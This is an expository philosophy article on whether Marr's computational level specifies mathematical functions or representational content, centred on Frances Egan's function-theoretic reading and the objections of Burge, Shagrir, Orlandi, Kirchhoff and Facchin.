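# Whether Marr's computational level specifies mathematical functions or representational content

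## What Marr's computational level is and why its meaning is disputed

David Marr (1945–1980) was a British neuroscientist who spent his last years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studying how the brain turns patterns of light on the eye into knowledge of a scene. Much of the lasting influence of his posthumous book *Vision* (1982) comes from its scheme for explaining any system that processes information, whether a brain or a machine. Marr held that a full explanation has three levels and that the top one, the computational level, matters most. At this level, the scientist states what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute.

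Philosophers have disagreed since the 1980s about what such a statement contains. Some think it specifies a mathematical function, while others think it describes what the system's states represent, such as edges, surfaces and distances. Marr left room for both readings because he worked out theories of particular visual tasks but did not carefully define the level. In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Oron Shagrir and William Bechtel describe his general remarks about it as "often brief and somewhat vague".

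### The three levels

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of the book, Marr traces the scheme to his disappointment with explaining the brain through single neurons. In the 1950s and 1960s, physiologists recording from single nerve cells had found some that respond to very specific things. Certain cells in a frog's retina fire at small dark moving spots, and one group reported cells in the cortex that respond to hands. Marr shared the excitement and in 1969 published a theory of the cerebellum as a memory device for motor skills. But he came to think that the theory, even if correct, would not help anyone program a mechanical arm. Similarly, if somebody found a cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother, we would still not know why the brain has it or how simpler cells could combine to produce it. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying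 bird flight through feathers alone, because the shape of a feather makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

In Marr's analogy with bird flight, the computational level corresponds to aerodynamics. Below it is the level of representation and algorithm, where the scientist explains which symbols or signals the system uses for inputs and outputs, and which step-by-step procedure turns inputs into outputs. The lowest level is the hardware that carries out the procedure. The levels constrain one another only loosely. A child who adds numbers from right to left, carrying when a column's total exceeds nine, may be following the same algorithm as a supermarket till, though the child uses neurons and the till uses transistors. Several algorithms can usually perform the same computation, some faster and some more tolerant of errors in the data.

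Other writers have renamed the levels in ways that favor the representational reading, because their names make the top level concern meaning by definition. *Marr's Three Levels* (McClamrock 1991) reports that the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called them the semantic, syntactic and physical levels. Some psychology textbooks call them content, form and medium. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who identified Marr's top level with a description in terms of beliefs and other contentful states, thought Marr's own word, "computational", was misleading because it suggests arithmetic.

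### The cash register

Marr's standard illustration is a cash register. It adds, so the first task is to understand addition, which maps a pair of numbers to a single number, such as (3, 4) to 7. The general properties of addition are the same regardless of how the numbers are written or which method is used to calculate the sum.

After describing what the cash register computes, Marr asks why it adds rather than multiplies. He answers with four rules that shoppers feel a fair bill must obey, each of which matches a property of addition.

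| Rule at the checkout | Property of addition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as the something | Zero | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| The order in which goods reach the cashier does not affect the total | Commutativity | 3 + 4 = 4 + 3 |
| Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each does not affect the total | Associativity | 3 + (4 + 5) = (3 + 4) + 5 |
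| Buying an item and returning it for a refund leaves total spending at zero | Inverses | 4 + (−4) = 0 |

A register that multiplied would break the first rule at once, since one free item would reduce the whole bill to nothing.

Marr adds that, by a mathematical theorem, these conditions define addition. As algebra they do not quite do so, because the four properties are the axioms of a commutative group, and other operations satisfy them too. A shop could cube each price, add the cubes and charge the cube root of the result. This operation has all four properties, but goods at $3 and $4 come to about $4.50 (27 plus 64 is 91, whose cube root is just under 4.5). The third rule excludes the operation if it is read literally, as a rule about cash. A customer who makes two piles and pays for each separately hands over $3 and then $4, for a total of $7, so the piles change the amount. The literal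 rule excludes the operation because cash payments already add up. Marr's conclusion survives, but it needs either that fact about money or a further formal condition, for instance (with prices in whole cents) that *n* items at one cent each cost *n* cents.

In the theory of vision, facts about the physical world take the place of the shop rules. Marr wanted constraints that were strong enough to determine a process and "generally true of the world". One is that most surfaces are smooth, which helps explain how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Such constraints are much harder to find than the rules of shopping. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, think Marr was too optimistic in assuming that the relevant facts about the environment would be apparent to the theorist, because often they are not.

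### Function, vehicle, content and individuation

Discussions of Marr use the word "function" in two senses. In mathematics, a function is a mapping that gives each input exactly one output. A car park's tariff is a function in this sense because every length of stay has one fee, though two lengths of stay may share a fee. "Function" can also mean purpose, as when a doctor says that the function of the heart is to pump blood, and readers of Marr easily slip from one sense to the other. *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision* (Francescotti, 1991) calls addition the primary function for which the cash register is designed, and says that the function of the visual system is to generate accurate representations of features of the environment. Accurate representation is a purpose, while addition is both a mapping and the register's purpose. The mathematical reading of Marr uses "function" to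 mean a mapping.

A vehicle is the physical thing that carries a meaning, and its content is that meaning. Egan adds in *How to Think about Mental Content* that it is the vehicles that have causal powers and produce behavior. In Marr's example, the Arabic, binary and Roman numerals 37, 100101 and XXXVII are different vehicles with the same content, the number thirty-seven. One vehicle can also have different contents. On a letter, 4/5 means the fourth of May in London and the fifth of April in New York.

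Numbers complicate talk of representation because a state can stand for both a number and something in the world. The figure 37 on a clinical thermometer stands for the number thirty-seven, and it also indicates that the patient has no fever. For states of a computing system, Egan calls the number the mathematical content and the worldly meaning the cognitive content. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, calls the worldly meaning specific content. Philosophers dispute the place of this worldly meaning, or representational content, in Marr's theory.

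To individuate states is to decide which of them are of the same kind. A chemist who classifies banknotes by paper and ink would group a genuine note with a flawless forgery. A bank would separate them because only one came from the official printer. The chemist and the bank agree on every physical fact about the two notes, but only the bank's classification depends on a note's history. Much of the dispute over Marr is about whether his theory classifies the states of a visual system in the chemist's way or the bank's.

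### Who can claim the cash register

Marr's answer to what the cash register does is that it adds, which fits easily with the mathematical reading. Addition relates numbers to numbers. The machine would still add if it were used to total rainfall or votes, so a statement of what it computes need not mention groceries. Bechtel and Shagrir do say that the top-level specification includes the claim that the machine's inputs and outputs represent numbers. Egan can agree, because this content is mathematical and does not involve prices.

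Defenders of representational content will point to Marr's question of why the register adds. All four rules concern goods, payments and refunds. The machine's states matter to the shopkeeper because they stand for prices, which is also why they should be added. If the same two figures stood for the length and breadth of a carpet, and the customer wanted its area, the right operation would be multiplication. Someone who knows that the register takes (3, 4) to 7, but not that 3 and 4 are prices, does not know why it adds, which is half of what Marr asked for.

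That argument has a gap, though, because the rules of fair purchase are facts about shopping. One can cite them to explain why an adding machine belongs on a shop counter and still deny that any state inside the machine represents a price. Similarly, facts about corks explain why a corkscrew suits wine bottles, but no part of a corkscrew represents corks. So explaining why a cash register adds might require facts about its surroundings but not representational content. The example is too simple to decide between these readings, because everyone already knows both what a register's digits stand for and what shops are like, and nobody has to choose which of the two explains why it adds.

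### What Marr wrote about vision itself

Marr's remarks on vision also support both readings. Near the end of the book, in an imagined conversation with a skeptic, Marr returns to his argument that the retina applies a particular filter to the image, smoothing it and then registering how brightness changes from place to place. He gives the formula for this filter and writes that, from a computational point of view, it is a "precise specification of what the retina does". He then shows the formula beside a slice of retina and a silicon chip that Graham Nudd of the Hughes Research Laboratories had built to perform the same operation. Marr maintains that the three are similar at the most general level of description, although the formula contains no term for an edge or a surface and the chip has never been used to navigate a room. This passage is the book's best support for the view that the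 computational level specifies a mathematical function.

Marr's *General Introduction* to the same book begins differently, with the plain man's view, which Marr adopts, that to see is to know "what is where by looking". On this view, vision works out from images what is around the viewer and where, and a brain that can do this must somehow represent that information. Marr's example is an airline reservation network. Understanding it requires knowing not just how computers work but also something about aircraft, time zones, fares and passengers' diets. In the late conversation with the skeptic, a few pages after discussing the retina, he distinguishes the visual systems of houseflies and people by what they represent. The fly "merely computes a couple of parameters" that steer it toward its mate, whereas people compute "explicit properties of the real visible surfaces".

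These passages do not directly contradict each other, because the retina is only one early stage of the visual system, and finding out what is where is the task of the whole system. Shagrir and Bechtel add that the retina passage covers what the retina does but not why. They compare it with Marr's remark about the output of the early filters. He writes that so far "we have no right to call these edges", and that if we do have the right, we must say so and say why. A reader on the mathematical side can take this as proof that the computation is complete before anyone mentions edges. Shagrir and Bechtel think the computational level still has to supply the justification Marr asks for. Their reading fits better with Marr's insistence that the why is the other half of this level of explanation, but it does not follow that he would have given that justification in terms of representational content.

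### The rival answers and what depends on them

Frances Egan holds that a computational-level theory specifies the mathematical function a system computes, and that talk of edges and surfaces is an informal gloss connecting the mathematics to the ability being explained. Tyler Burge, whose 1986 paper on Marr began much of the debate, holds that the theory is about what visual states represent and classifies them by that content. Shagrir and Bechtel hold that the level specifies a mathematical function together with the facts about the environment that make it the right one for the task. In *Marr on computational-level theories*, Shagrir (2010) says that the "why" part of the theory explains why the computed function is appropriate. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver propose that the level is an incomplete sketch of the machinery, but their proposal has little to do with the dispute over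 content.

Egan also puts general facts about the environment inside the theory. In her *precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, her 2025 book, she calls them its "ecological component" and moves only content out to the commentary. Those who do find content in Marr's theory disagree about what kind it is. Shagrir's *Content Computation and Externalism* lists Burge, Patricia Kitcher, Martin Davies and Lawrence Shapiro as holding that the content depends partly on the perceiver's surroundings, and Gabriel Segal and Peter Morton as holding that it does not. The same paper describes all of them as a minority, since most philosophers deny that computational theories classify states by content.

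The choice between these readings affects whether two physically identical perceivers must be in the same visual states. Individualism, which Egan discusses in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, is the view that they must, even if their surroundings differ. If Marr's theory specifies only a mathematical function, it is compatible with individualism, because the duplicates compute the same function wherever they are. If the theory classifies states by what they represent, and what they represent depends partly on the perceiver's surroundings, then a respected scientific theory allows physical duplicates to be in different visual states. Burge drew that conclusion. Francescotti rejected it, although he agreed that Marr's theory refers constantly to the environment and to representations of it.

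The choice also affects what the sciences of the mind can claim to explain. Egan wants computational psychology to provide a foundation for the study of mind, so she thinks it should not presuppose meaning. If content is part of the theory, the theory uses meaning from the start, and the source of that meaning still has to be explained. The debate continues. In a review of Egan's *Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) presents Egan's position as an alternative to both realism about content and fictionalism, which treats talk of content as a useful fiction.

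Shagrir raises a worry about Egan's view, which treats computational structures as being as real as written texts and maps but treats cognitive content as a gloss, or commentary. Shagrir believes that what a device's states represent helps determine which mathematical function it computes. If he is right and content is a gloss, then the computation itself is at least partly a gloss.

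## The function-theoretic reading of Marr

Egan's mathematical reading of Marr began in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* (1991), a reply to Burge. In her 2025 book she still defends the claim that Marr's top level specifies a mathematical function and does not classify states by what they represent, but she has revised much of the rest of the account, including where numbers belong and how much the theory must include about the environment.

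Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, calls a description function-theoretic if it characterizes a system by the mathematical function it computes. Such a description leaves out the ability that the system serves, such as sight, and the surroundings in which the system normally works. One of her examples is Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory of reaching, in which the brain works out how to move the hand to a cup by subtracting the hand's position from the cup's. Egan points out that a mariner could find the course to buried treasure in the same way, by subtracting the ship's position from the treasure's. If the hand or ship is at (2, 1) and the cup or treasure is at (5, 5), the answer is (3, 4). The term "vector subtraction" describes both calculations without referring to hands or ships.

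### How a physical system can add

Circuits and brains don't contain numbers, so Egan has to explain how a physical system can compute a function on numbers. She uses the example of an adding device. On her account, a physical system adds if we can pair its types of physical state with numbers so that whenever it goes into the state paired with *n* and then the state paired with *m*, this causes it to go into the state paired with *n* + *m*.

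In her 1992 paper, Egan divides the pairing into two steps. A realization function groups the many physical conditions of a device into a few types. An interpretation function then assigns something to each type, which for an adder is a number. A very small adder that runs on voltages might work like this:

| Voltage | Type of state (realization function) | Number (interpretation function) |
|---|---|---|
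| 0 to 1 | A | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | B | 1 |
| 4 to 5 | C | 2 |

Suppose the device is wired so that A followed by A produces A, A and B in either order produce B, and B followed by B produces C. Under the interpretation in the last column, the device takes 0 and 0 to 0, 0 and 1 to 1, and 1 and 1 to 2. The realization function groups 2.1 and 2.9 volts under the same type of state, so the difference between them is irrelevant. An adder made of cogs has no voltages to group, so it would need a different realization function, but we could pair its types of state with the same numbers.

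In *Interpretational Semantics*, Robert Cummins had already compared this arrangement to London's Tower Bridge. The lower span is the physical process that leads from button presses to a display, the upper span is addition, and the interpretation joins the two.

Pairing a system's physical states with numbers is not always enough to make it an adding machine. In *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999), Egan denies that the wall behind her is one. Someone could label the wall's states with the right numbers, but they would have to do the sums themselves to assign the labels, whereas in the voltage adder the wiring does the addition.

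The pairing also makes sense of mistakes. A calculator that has fallen into water may go into the states for 2 and 3 and then fail to go into the state for 5. This sequence of physical states is a wrong sum only if we treat the calculator as an adder. Egan thinks some human failures have the same explanation. A drunk person's hand may overshoot the cup because the brain has miscalculated the difference between the two positions.

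Egan has changed her view of whether numbers are part of the theory. In 1992 she treated whatever an interpretation function assigns, whether numbers or features of a scene, as part of the theory's presentation and not of the theory itself. This conflicted with her claim that the theory specifies functions mathematically, since the voltage device adds only if its states stand for numbers. By 1999 she granted in a footnote that specifying the mathematical function already gives a semantic description. Her later papers treat mathematical content as essential to the theory and exclude only content about the world. Unlike her 1992 view, this position fits her definition of an adder, though whether a voltage can really represent a number is a further question.

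### The filter in the retina

Egan's main example is the filter ∇²G ∗ I(x, y), which Marr attributed to the retina.

- I(x, y) is the brightness of the image at a point, where x gives the point's horizontal position and y its vertical position.
- The asterisk stands for convolution. To convolve an image with a pattern of weights, center the pattern on each point in turn, multiply the brightness of every point it covers by the weight that falls there, and add up the results.
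- G is a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, which in two dimensions has the shape of a round hill. As a pattern of weights it blurs the image, because each point takes on an average of its neighborhood. The constant σ sets the width of the hill and so the amount of blur.
- ∇² is the Laplacian, which adds the second derivative in the horizontal direction to the second derivative in the vertical direction. A second derivative measures how fast a rate of change is itself changing, so the Laplacian is zero where brightness is constant and also where it rises steadily.

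Blurring the image and then taking the Laplacian gives the same result as one convolution with the Laplacian of the Gaussian. At a distance r from the center, the weight in that combined pattern is

∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴) (1 − r²/2σ²) exp(−r²/2σ²).

The weight is negative near the center, zero at a distance of about 1.4σ, and positive beyond that. Each output therefore measures how a small patch of the image differs from its surroundings.

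A one-row image shows how this is useful. The example leaves out the blurring for now and replaces the second derivative with the second difference, which is the sum of the brightnesses of a point's two neighbors minus twice the brightness of the point itself.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Second difference | – | 0 | 40 | −40 | 0 | – |

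At the third point the sum is 10 + 50 − 20 = 40, and at the fourth it is 10 + 50 − 100 = −40. The end points have only one neighbor each, so they get no value. The output changes sign between the third and fourth points, where the brightness jumps. Marr called such a sign change a zero-crossing.

The blurring reduces the effect of stray readings. One false reading of 16 in a long row of 10s produces a second difference of −12, which could be mistaken for a faint edge. Suppose we first replace every reading with the average of itself and its two neighbors. The stray reading then produces second differences of at most 2 in magnitude, a sixth of the earlier size, while a jump from 10 to 50 still produces about 13, a third of its earlier size. A Gaussian has a similar effect, with weights that fall off gradually. Marr and Hildreth (1980) proposed using filters of several widths because brightness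 in natural images changes over a wide range of scales.

The arithmetic does not depend on light. The same six numbers could be air pressures at an ear at six successive instants. The second differences would again be 0, 40, −40 and 0, and the change of sign would now mark a sudden rise in pressure, such as the start of a clap. Egan finds it plausible that each sense has a mechanism like this, since it only smooths a curve. The full filter needs a two-dimensional array, but hearing could supply one, such as the loudness at each pitch and time.

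The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff denies that the brain literally computes this function. In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), he argues that Egan mistakes properties of the model for properties of the visual system. Egan replies in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* that scientific descriptions normally idealize and can still be approximately true of their objects. She adds that if noise and idealization were enough to stop brains from computing, laptops would not compute either. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Kirchhoff responds that the formula assumes a noise-free image and a convolution over an infinite area, and that neurons cannot perform infinite integrals.

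Kirchhoff is right about the exact formula, but a retina that sums over a small patch still computes some function close to the Laplacian of a Gaussian. Engineers accept similar substitutes. *Zero Crossings of the Laplacian of a Gaussian of the Image Brightness* explains that the difference between two Gaussians of suitable widths approximates the filter well. The substitute is also a mathematical function, and it has no more to do with edges than the original does. So Kirchhoff's objection bears on which function the retina computes, and doesn't support the view that the theory is about what the retina represents.

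### From the function to the classification of states

Egan uses the filter to argue for a conclusion about how Marr's theory classifies visual states. Set out by its premises, the argument is this:

1. We can define the function that a visual mechanism computes without mentioning vision.
2. The mechanism would compute that function in any surroundings.
3. The theory classifies the mechanism's states by their part in what the mechanism does, which is to compute that function.
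4. Therefore the theory does not classify the states by what they represent in the scene.

The independence of the function from vision is hard to dispute, given that the same arithmetic works on brightness and on air pressure.

To support the claim about surroundings, Egan imagines the filter in a world where light behaves very differently, or in a brain kept alive in a vat, and maintains that it would still compute the Laplacian of a Gaussian. She accepts that heat or alcohol can stop a device from computing its usual function, so she must mean any surroundings in which the mechanism works normally.

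An opponent can object that some visual mechanisms compute physical quantities. For example, one mechanism computes depth by comparing the images in the two eyes, and it would no longer compute depth if light traveled along bent paths. Egan agrees, but replies that the mechanism would still produce the same mathematical output, even though those numbers would not be depths.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the theory classifies states by the function computed. Someone who thinks the mechanism's job is to find edges will reject that claim but can accept the other premises.

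Egan's original defense appeals to the purpose of Marr's theory, which is supposed to describe the mechanisms behind our visual abilities. Those mechanisms do not change when a person moves to a different environment. Egan imagines moving a person of whom Marr's theory is true to a world where, by Burge's standards, her visual states would represent different things. If the theory included those contents, a different theory would now be true of her, even though her visual system had not changed. Egan finds this implausible, because Marr did not intend his theory to hold of people only in their present environment. She concedes that the case does not rule out a theory about content that stays the same in both worlds. But such content would have to cover every possible normal cause of a state, and she doubts that such a miscellaneous list could explain anything.

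In the 1992 paper, Egan also argues from the realization function, which determines which physical conditions count as the same computational state and depends only on the device's physical features. Two physically identical devices allow the same groupings of physical conditions, so she concludes that they cannot differ computationally. While the formal details are missing, a theorist may still pick out a state as the one that stands for an edge, but Egan regards this as a temporary way of referring to it. She argues that a formal description must exist, because without one nobody could program the process, and the theory would not provide the promised mechanical account.

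These arguments make a good case that a theory of vision can classify states without mentioning their content, and that a programmer would eventually have to classify them that way. Whether Marr's own theory does so depends on what he wrote.

### Edges, bars and Marr's word "representation"

Marr's text best supports Egan's reading on the early stages of vision. Besides the passage on the retina's formula, she relies on his account of the primal sketch, a record of how brightness changes across the image. Its basic elements have names like "edge", "bar", "blob" and "termination". Marr's caution about the word "edge" also applies to these names, because a single element does not reliably correspond to anything physical, such as the boundary of an object. Egan adds that the later processes, which group the elements, depend only on the elements' position, length, width and orientation. Some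 mechanisms work directly on zero-crossings, which Marr thinks are not yet "physically meaningful".

*Zero Crossing Detector*, a guide to image processing, gives much the same warning. Zero-crossings often occur at edges, but also in places that are hard to connect with an edge, so the guide recommends thinking of the method as a feature detector rather than specifically an edge detector.

In *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, Egan (2018) writes EDGE in capitals to show that it is a label for a structure. She says a theorist could have called it "INTERNAL STRUCTURE #17". The name EDGE only reminds the reader how the structure contributes to a process that ends with knowledge of the scene.

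One difficulty for this reading is that Marr also calls the elements "descriptions of an image", and a description of an image is about something, even if it is not about the scene. The philosopher Gabriel Segal concluded that "edge" has content in the theory, but that this content does not depend on the surroundings. Egan replies that a structure can vary with features of the image without representing them, and that nothing in the theory requires the further claim that it represents them. This appeal to economy is reasonable, but Marr's wording favors Segal's view.

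The warning about edges also does not apply to later stages such as the 2.5-D sketch, which records the depth and orientation of visible surfaces from the viewer's position. Egan allows that we can consistently interpret this sketch as about the scene. She has to rely on her general argument about classification to keep that interpretation out of the theory.

The linguist Noam Chomsky takes a more extreme view. In a 1995 paper that Egan discusses, he writes that the theory of vision contains no notion like "content" or "representation of". Marr described his subject as "a mapping from one representation to another". Chomsky takes "representation" here to name a type of inner state, much as "unicorn picture" names a type of picture although there are no unicorns. He denies that it means a relation between an inner state and something the state is about. He compares such representations to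 the mental image of a rotating cube. A real cube could produce that image, but so could brief flashes on a screen, some other stimulation of the retina, or imagination. Chomsky sees no need to ask what the image represents.

Egan agrees with Chomsky that the theory classifies structures by their part in the processing, but she thinks he gives up too much. If any state between input and output in an intelligent system is a representation, far too many things are representations. A theory of vision also has to explain abilities that concern the world, such as seeing what is where, and Chomsky has no way to connect the theory with them. In terms of the adder, Egan says that Chomsky removes the upper span of the bridge, while she keeps it and puts numbers on it. Marr's formula supports her, because the Laplacian of a Gaussian is a function on numbers, and without the upper span we cannot say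 that the retina computes it.

### What one learns by recognizing an integrator

The benefits of a function-theoretic description are clearest in a case from outside Marr's work, the system that holds the eyes still. People can keep their eyes at a chosen angle for twenty seconds or more, even in complete darkness. They cannot then see where their eyes point, so the most plausible explanation is that the brain remembers the position. However, the input to this memory is a series of brief pulses that carry the velocity of each movement.

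In the 1990s, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung proposed that a network in the brainstem keeps a running total of eye-movement pulses, adding those for one direction and subtracting those for the other. If the eyes start at 0 degrees and then move 10 degrees right, 5 right and 8 left, the total goes to 10, then 15, then 7. The network is computing position from velocity, which in calculus is called integration. An eye that turns at 200 degrees a second for a twentieth of a second has turned 10 degrees. A second network uses the total to adjust the eye muscles so that they hold the eyes in position.

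Egan describes a theorist recognizing what a network computes: "I see what it's doing . . . it's an integrator!" The theorist now sees that a seeming jumble of inputs and outputs follows a rule, and can use that rule to predict how the network will respond to untested sequences of pulses. The theorist can also draw on what mathematicians already know about integration, including several ways of carrying it out.

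None of this requires matching the mathematics to parts of the brain one by one. In Seung's model, every unit connects to every other, and any unit can receive input. After each pulse, the network settles into one of a continuous line of stable patterns of activity, each corresponding to a different eye position. Only the state of the whole network stores the position. Some philosophers, including David Kaplan and Carl Craver, hold that a model is explanatory only to the extent that its variables correspond to components of the mechanism. Egan takes the integrator as a counterexample because the eye position in the model corresponds to no component, yet learning that the network integrates is explanatory.

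She does not count every good mathematical fit as a computation. The planets move as Kepler's laws describe, for example, without computing those laws. She claims that the brainstem network keeps the eyes steady by integrating.

The example is better evidence that the mathematics is useful than that content is dispensable. Neuroscientists describe the network as taking eye velocities as input and producing eye positions as output, and these are physical quantities. Someone on Burge's side could say that the network integrates represented velocities to reach a represented position. Egan notes that her argument in the 2017 paper does not depend on any particular view of representational content.

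### How a function can help to explain seeing

A device can compute the Laplacian of a Gaussian without seeing anything, as the silicon chip that Marr compared to the retina presumably did, so the function alone does not explain sight. Christopher Peacocke made a version of this objection in 1994. Seeing that a surface is close involves being in a state with content. Peacocke argued that if a computational theory refers only to content-independent features of states, it seems able to explain only those features, which leaves the seeing unexplained.

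Egan answers by adding facts about the normal environment. On her account, a system exercises an ability such as sight by computing a mathematical function in a particular context. For the filter, the relevant fact is that sharp changes in brightness that appear together at several scales usually have a physical cause in the scene, such as a change in depth, surface orientation, illumination or reflectance. In our world, then, a mechanism that helps locate these brightness changes also helps the organism locate the boundaries of objects. In a world where light behaved differently, the mechanism could compute the same function but be useless for seeing.

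The environment matters even more to the explanation in Marr's colleague Shimon Ullman's theory of how we see the shape of moving objects. Ullman proved that three views of four points on a rigid object, not all in one plane, are enough to determine how the points are arranged in depth. In his theory, the visual system computes the only rigid arrangement that fits the views. This usually gives the true shape, because most objects around us keep their shape as they move. For objects that change shape as they move, such as jellyfish, the same calculation would often give the wrong shape even when done correctly.

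On Egan's account, a person can misperceive even when the computation is carried out correctly. In dim light, someone may mistake a shadow for the edge of an object. The filter has computed its usual function, but in conditions where that is not enough to see correctly. When a drunk person reaches for a cup and misses, however, the computation itself has gone wrong.

Egan seems to have changed her mind about whether such environmental facts are enough. In 1992 she treated them as a supplement to the computational theory. In her 1999 reply to Peacocke, she wrote that we can explain how the visual system detects depth only if we take its states to represent properties of the scene, although this interpretation does not classify the states. Since 2014 she has counted the environmental facts as part of the theory and has held that content is, strictly speaking, unnecessary for the explanation.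 According to the 2018 paper, the theory consists of the functions computed, the algorithms, the structures they maintain, the processes defined over those structures, and the facts about the environment. Saying that a structure represents an edge is then, in Egan's word, "shorthand" for facts about what the structure normally varies with.

The later answer to Peacocke is cleaner, because the earlier one used content to explain vision in a way that the theory itself could not account for. The later answer is also riskier, because the whole explanation of sight now depends on the claim that "this structure normally occurs when there is an edge" can replace "this structure represents an edge" without losing anything that a theory of vision has to explain.

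## Whether a physical state can represent a number

A written 5 stands for a number because people use it that way. Nobody uses the activity of nerve cells as numerals, but on Egan's account the retina computes a function on numbers, so its states must stand for numbers in some sense. If they really do, her theory includes a kind of meaning that she has to explain. If they don't, she has to explain what makes it true that the retina computes this function.

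### What mathematical content is

A type of state has the number *n* as its mathematical content, relative to a function F, if the interpretation function assigns *n* to it and the system's normal changes of state, interpreted in the same way, match F. In the voltage adder, for example, these changes match addition.

Input states then represent the function's arguments, and output states represent its values. These contents can be single numbers, vectors (as in the theory of reaching) or truth values (as in a logic gate). Egan considers this content essential to a computational description, because a mechanism that computed a different function would be a different computational mechanism.

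Mathematical content differs from cognitive content, which is about things such as light or surfaces. A vision scientist who says that the filter's inputs represent light intensities is describing their cognitive content. The mathematical content of the same inputs is an array of numbers. The phrase "intensity values" can refer to either. Egan (2026) uses it in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* when she gives the filter as an example of mathematical content. To fit her definition, the values must be bare numbers such as 10 and 50, not the brightness they measure.

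A state can also represent a number without containing a numeral. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020), draws an adder in three layers, with physical states at the bottom, numerals in the middle and numbers at the top. The numerals are the vehicles in the adder, but in a retina the vehicles would be patterns of nerve activity, so the absence of digits in the eye is no objection to her view.

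A physical state needs more than a numerical description to have mathematical content. A stone can weigh seven grams without computing anything. Egan requires a set of states whose causal relations match a function and underlie some ability. On her account, such states can also be wrong, unlike a stone's weight, as when a faulty calculator misrepresents a sum.

### The comparison with measurement

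According to Orlandi, Egan's 2025 book explains the pairing of states with numbers by comparing it to measurement. We pair masses with numbers so that relations between the masses match relations between the numbers. For example, a three-gram stone and a four-gram stone together balance a seven-gram stone, and 3 + 4 = 7. The match is a fact about the stones, but the third stone's mass has no further relation to the number seven, which Egan calls its "numerical representative".

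This comparison shows how numbers can accurately describe something that contains no numbers, and that some facts about the numbers come from the scale. On the Celsius scale, 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) quotes a passage in which Egan notes that 212 on the Fahrenheit scale and 100 on the Celsius scale can pick out the same physical magnitude.

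However, the comparison with measurement does not support the word "content". In measurement, the number represents the mass, not the other way round, whereas mathematical content is supposed to be something that the physical state represents. If a state of the retina is related to its number only as a stone's mass is related to seven, the state does not represent anything.

Orlandi also doubts that mathematical content is really content. A mapping can specify a system's causal organization and predict its behavior, but Orlandi sees little explanatory value in adding that the system represents numbers. Egan wrote in 2014 that to describe a mechanism as computing a function "just is" to treat its inputs and outputs as representing arguments and values. This makes it true by definition that the system represents numbers, but saying so then adds nothing to the mapping.

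Orlandi reports that realists about representation also ask why the mapping succeeds at all. They answer that the system's states really have content. For an adder, though, the wiring is enough to explain why the mapping succeeds.

Units cause another difficulty. The voltage adder in the previous section had states A, B and C, which we paired with 0, 1 and 2. If we pair them with 0, 10 and 20 instead, the device still computes addition, since B followed by B produces C and 10 + 10 = 20, but B now represents 10 instead of 1.

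The philosopher Michael Rescorla raised a similar worry about models that treat perception as probabilistic inference, arguing that their mathematical functions are artifacts of our measurement units. Egan compared this to thinking that anyone who says a device adds is committed to base 10. Her reply addresses notation but not units. Decimal 10 and binary 1010 are the same number, but the number that measures a length changes with the unit, from 10 in inches to 25.4 in centimeters. Egan can still say that the device adds, but not which number B represents. She seems untroubled by this, writing in 2026 that there is "little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors".

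### Facchin's argument that mappings are too cheap

The philosopher Marco Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents* (2024), holds Egan to the standards by which she rejects other theories of content. His main argument runs as follows:

1. A theory of content should assign definite contents, allow for misrepresentation and fit scientific practice. It should also explain content through facts that do not already involve meaning, and should not imply that almost everything represents.
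2. Egan excuses cognitive content from the demand for such an explanation because it belongs to the gloss. Mathematical content belongs to the theory itself, so the excuse does not cover it.
3. The only explanation she suggests is that a state represents a number because an interpretation function pairs the two.
4. Every device has many possible interpretation functions.
5. Mathematical content is therefore either unexplained or indefinite, and a state with no definite content cannot misrepresent anything.

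To show how easy interpretations are to come by, Facchin imagines a device that adds numbers from 1 to 9. We could pair its states with American presidents, in order of office, instead of numbers. When the device maps 7 and 9 to 16, it also maps Jackson and Harrison to Lincoln.

Facchin also thinks Egan's account is circular. Egan seems to hold that a system computes a function because it represents the arguments and values, but also that it represents them because it computes the function. Cummins would avoid the circle by putting computation first, which requires an account of computing that does not presuppose content. Facchin thinks no existing account is adequate. Some make representation a condition of computing, which restores the circle. Others require only a mapping, but then even a stone computes something, because we can group all its conditions into a single state that always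 leads to itself. Mechanistic accounts exclude the stone by counting only mechanisms whose purpose is to compute, but they still leave contents indefinite.

His simplest example is a device that has two states and turns each into the other. If we label one state "true" and the other "false", the device computes negation, and it still does if we swap the labels. So even someone who treats the device as a logic gate and knows which function it computes cannot tell which state represents truth.

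Egan accepts much of this. In 2014 she wrote that "mappings are cheap" and that mathematical content probably has no naturalistic explanation, but she denied that computational theories need one. In 2020 she added that she offers no general theory of representation, so her view does not imply that Venus flytraps represent anything. According to Shagrir, her answer to Facchin in the 2025 book is that deviant mappings explain nothing. Mathematical content serves to characterize the causal organization behind the ability we want to explain.

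This is a good reason to prefer numbers to presidents, but it does not come from causal organization alone. The presidential labels only rename the numbers, so they match the device's workings exactly as well. But nobody can use the presidential rule without adding. To predict what follows Jackson and Harrison, we have to recall that they were the seventh and ninth presidents, add, and look up the sixteenth. Numbers explain more because we already understand addition, and Egan says that mathematical content has this kind of pragmatic rationale. But her answer does not decide between the two labelings of the negation device, which are equally useful. Shagrir thinks it also fails for a gate that we can read as either AND or OR.

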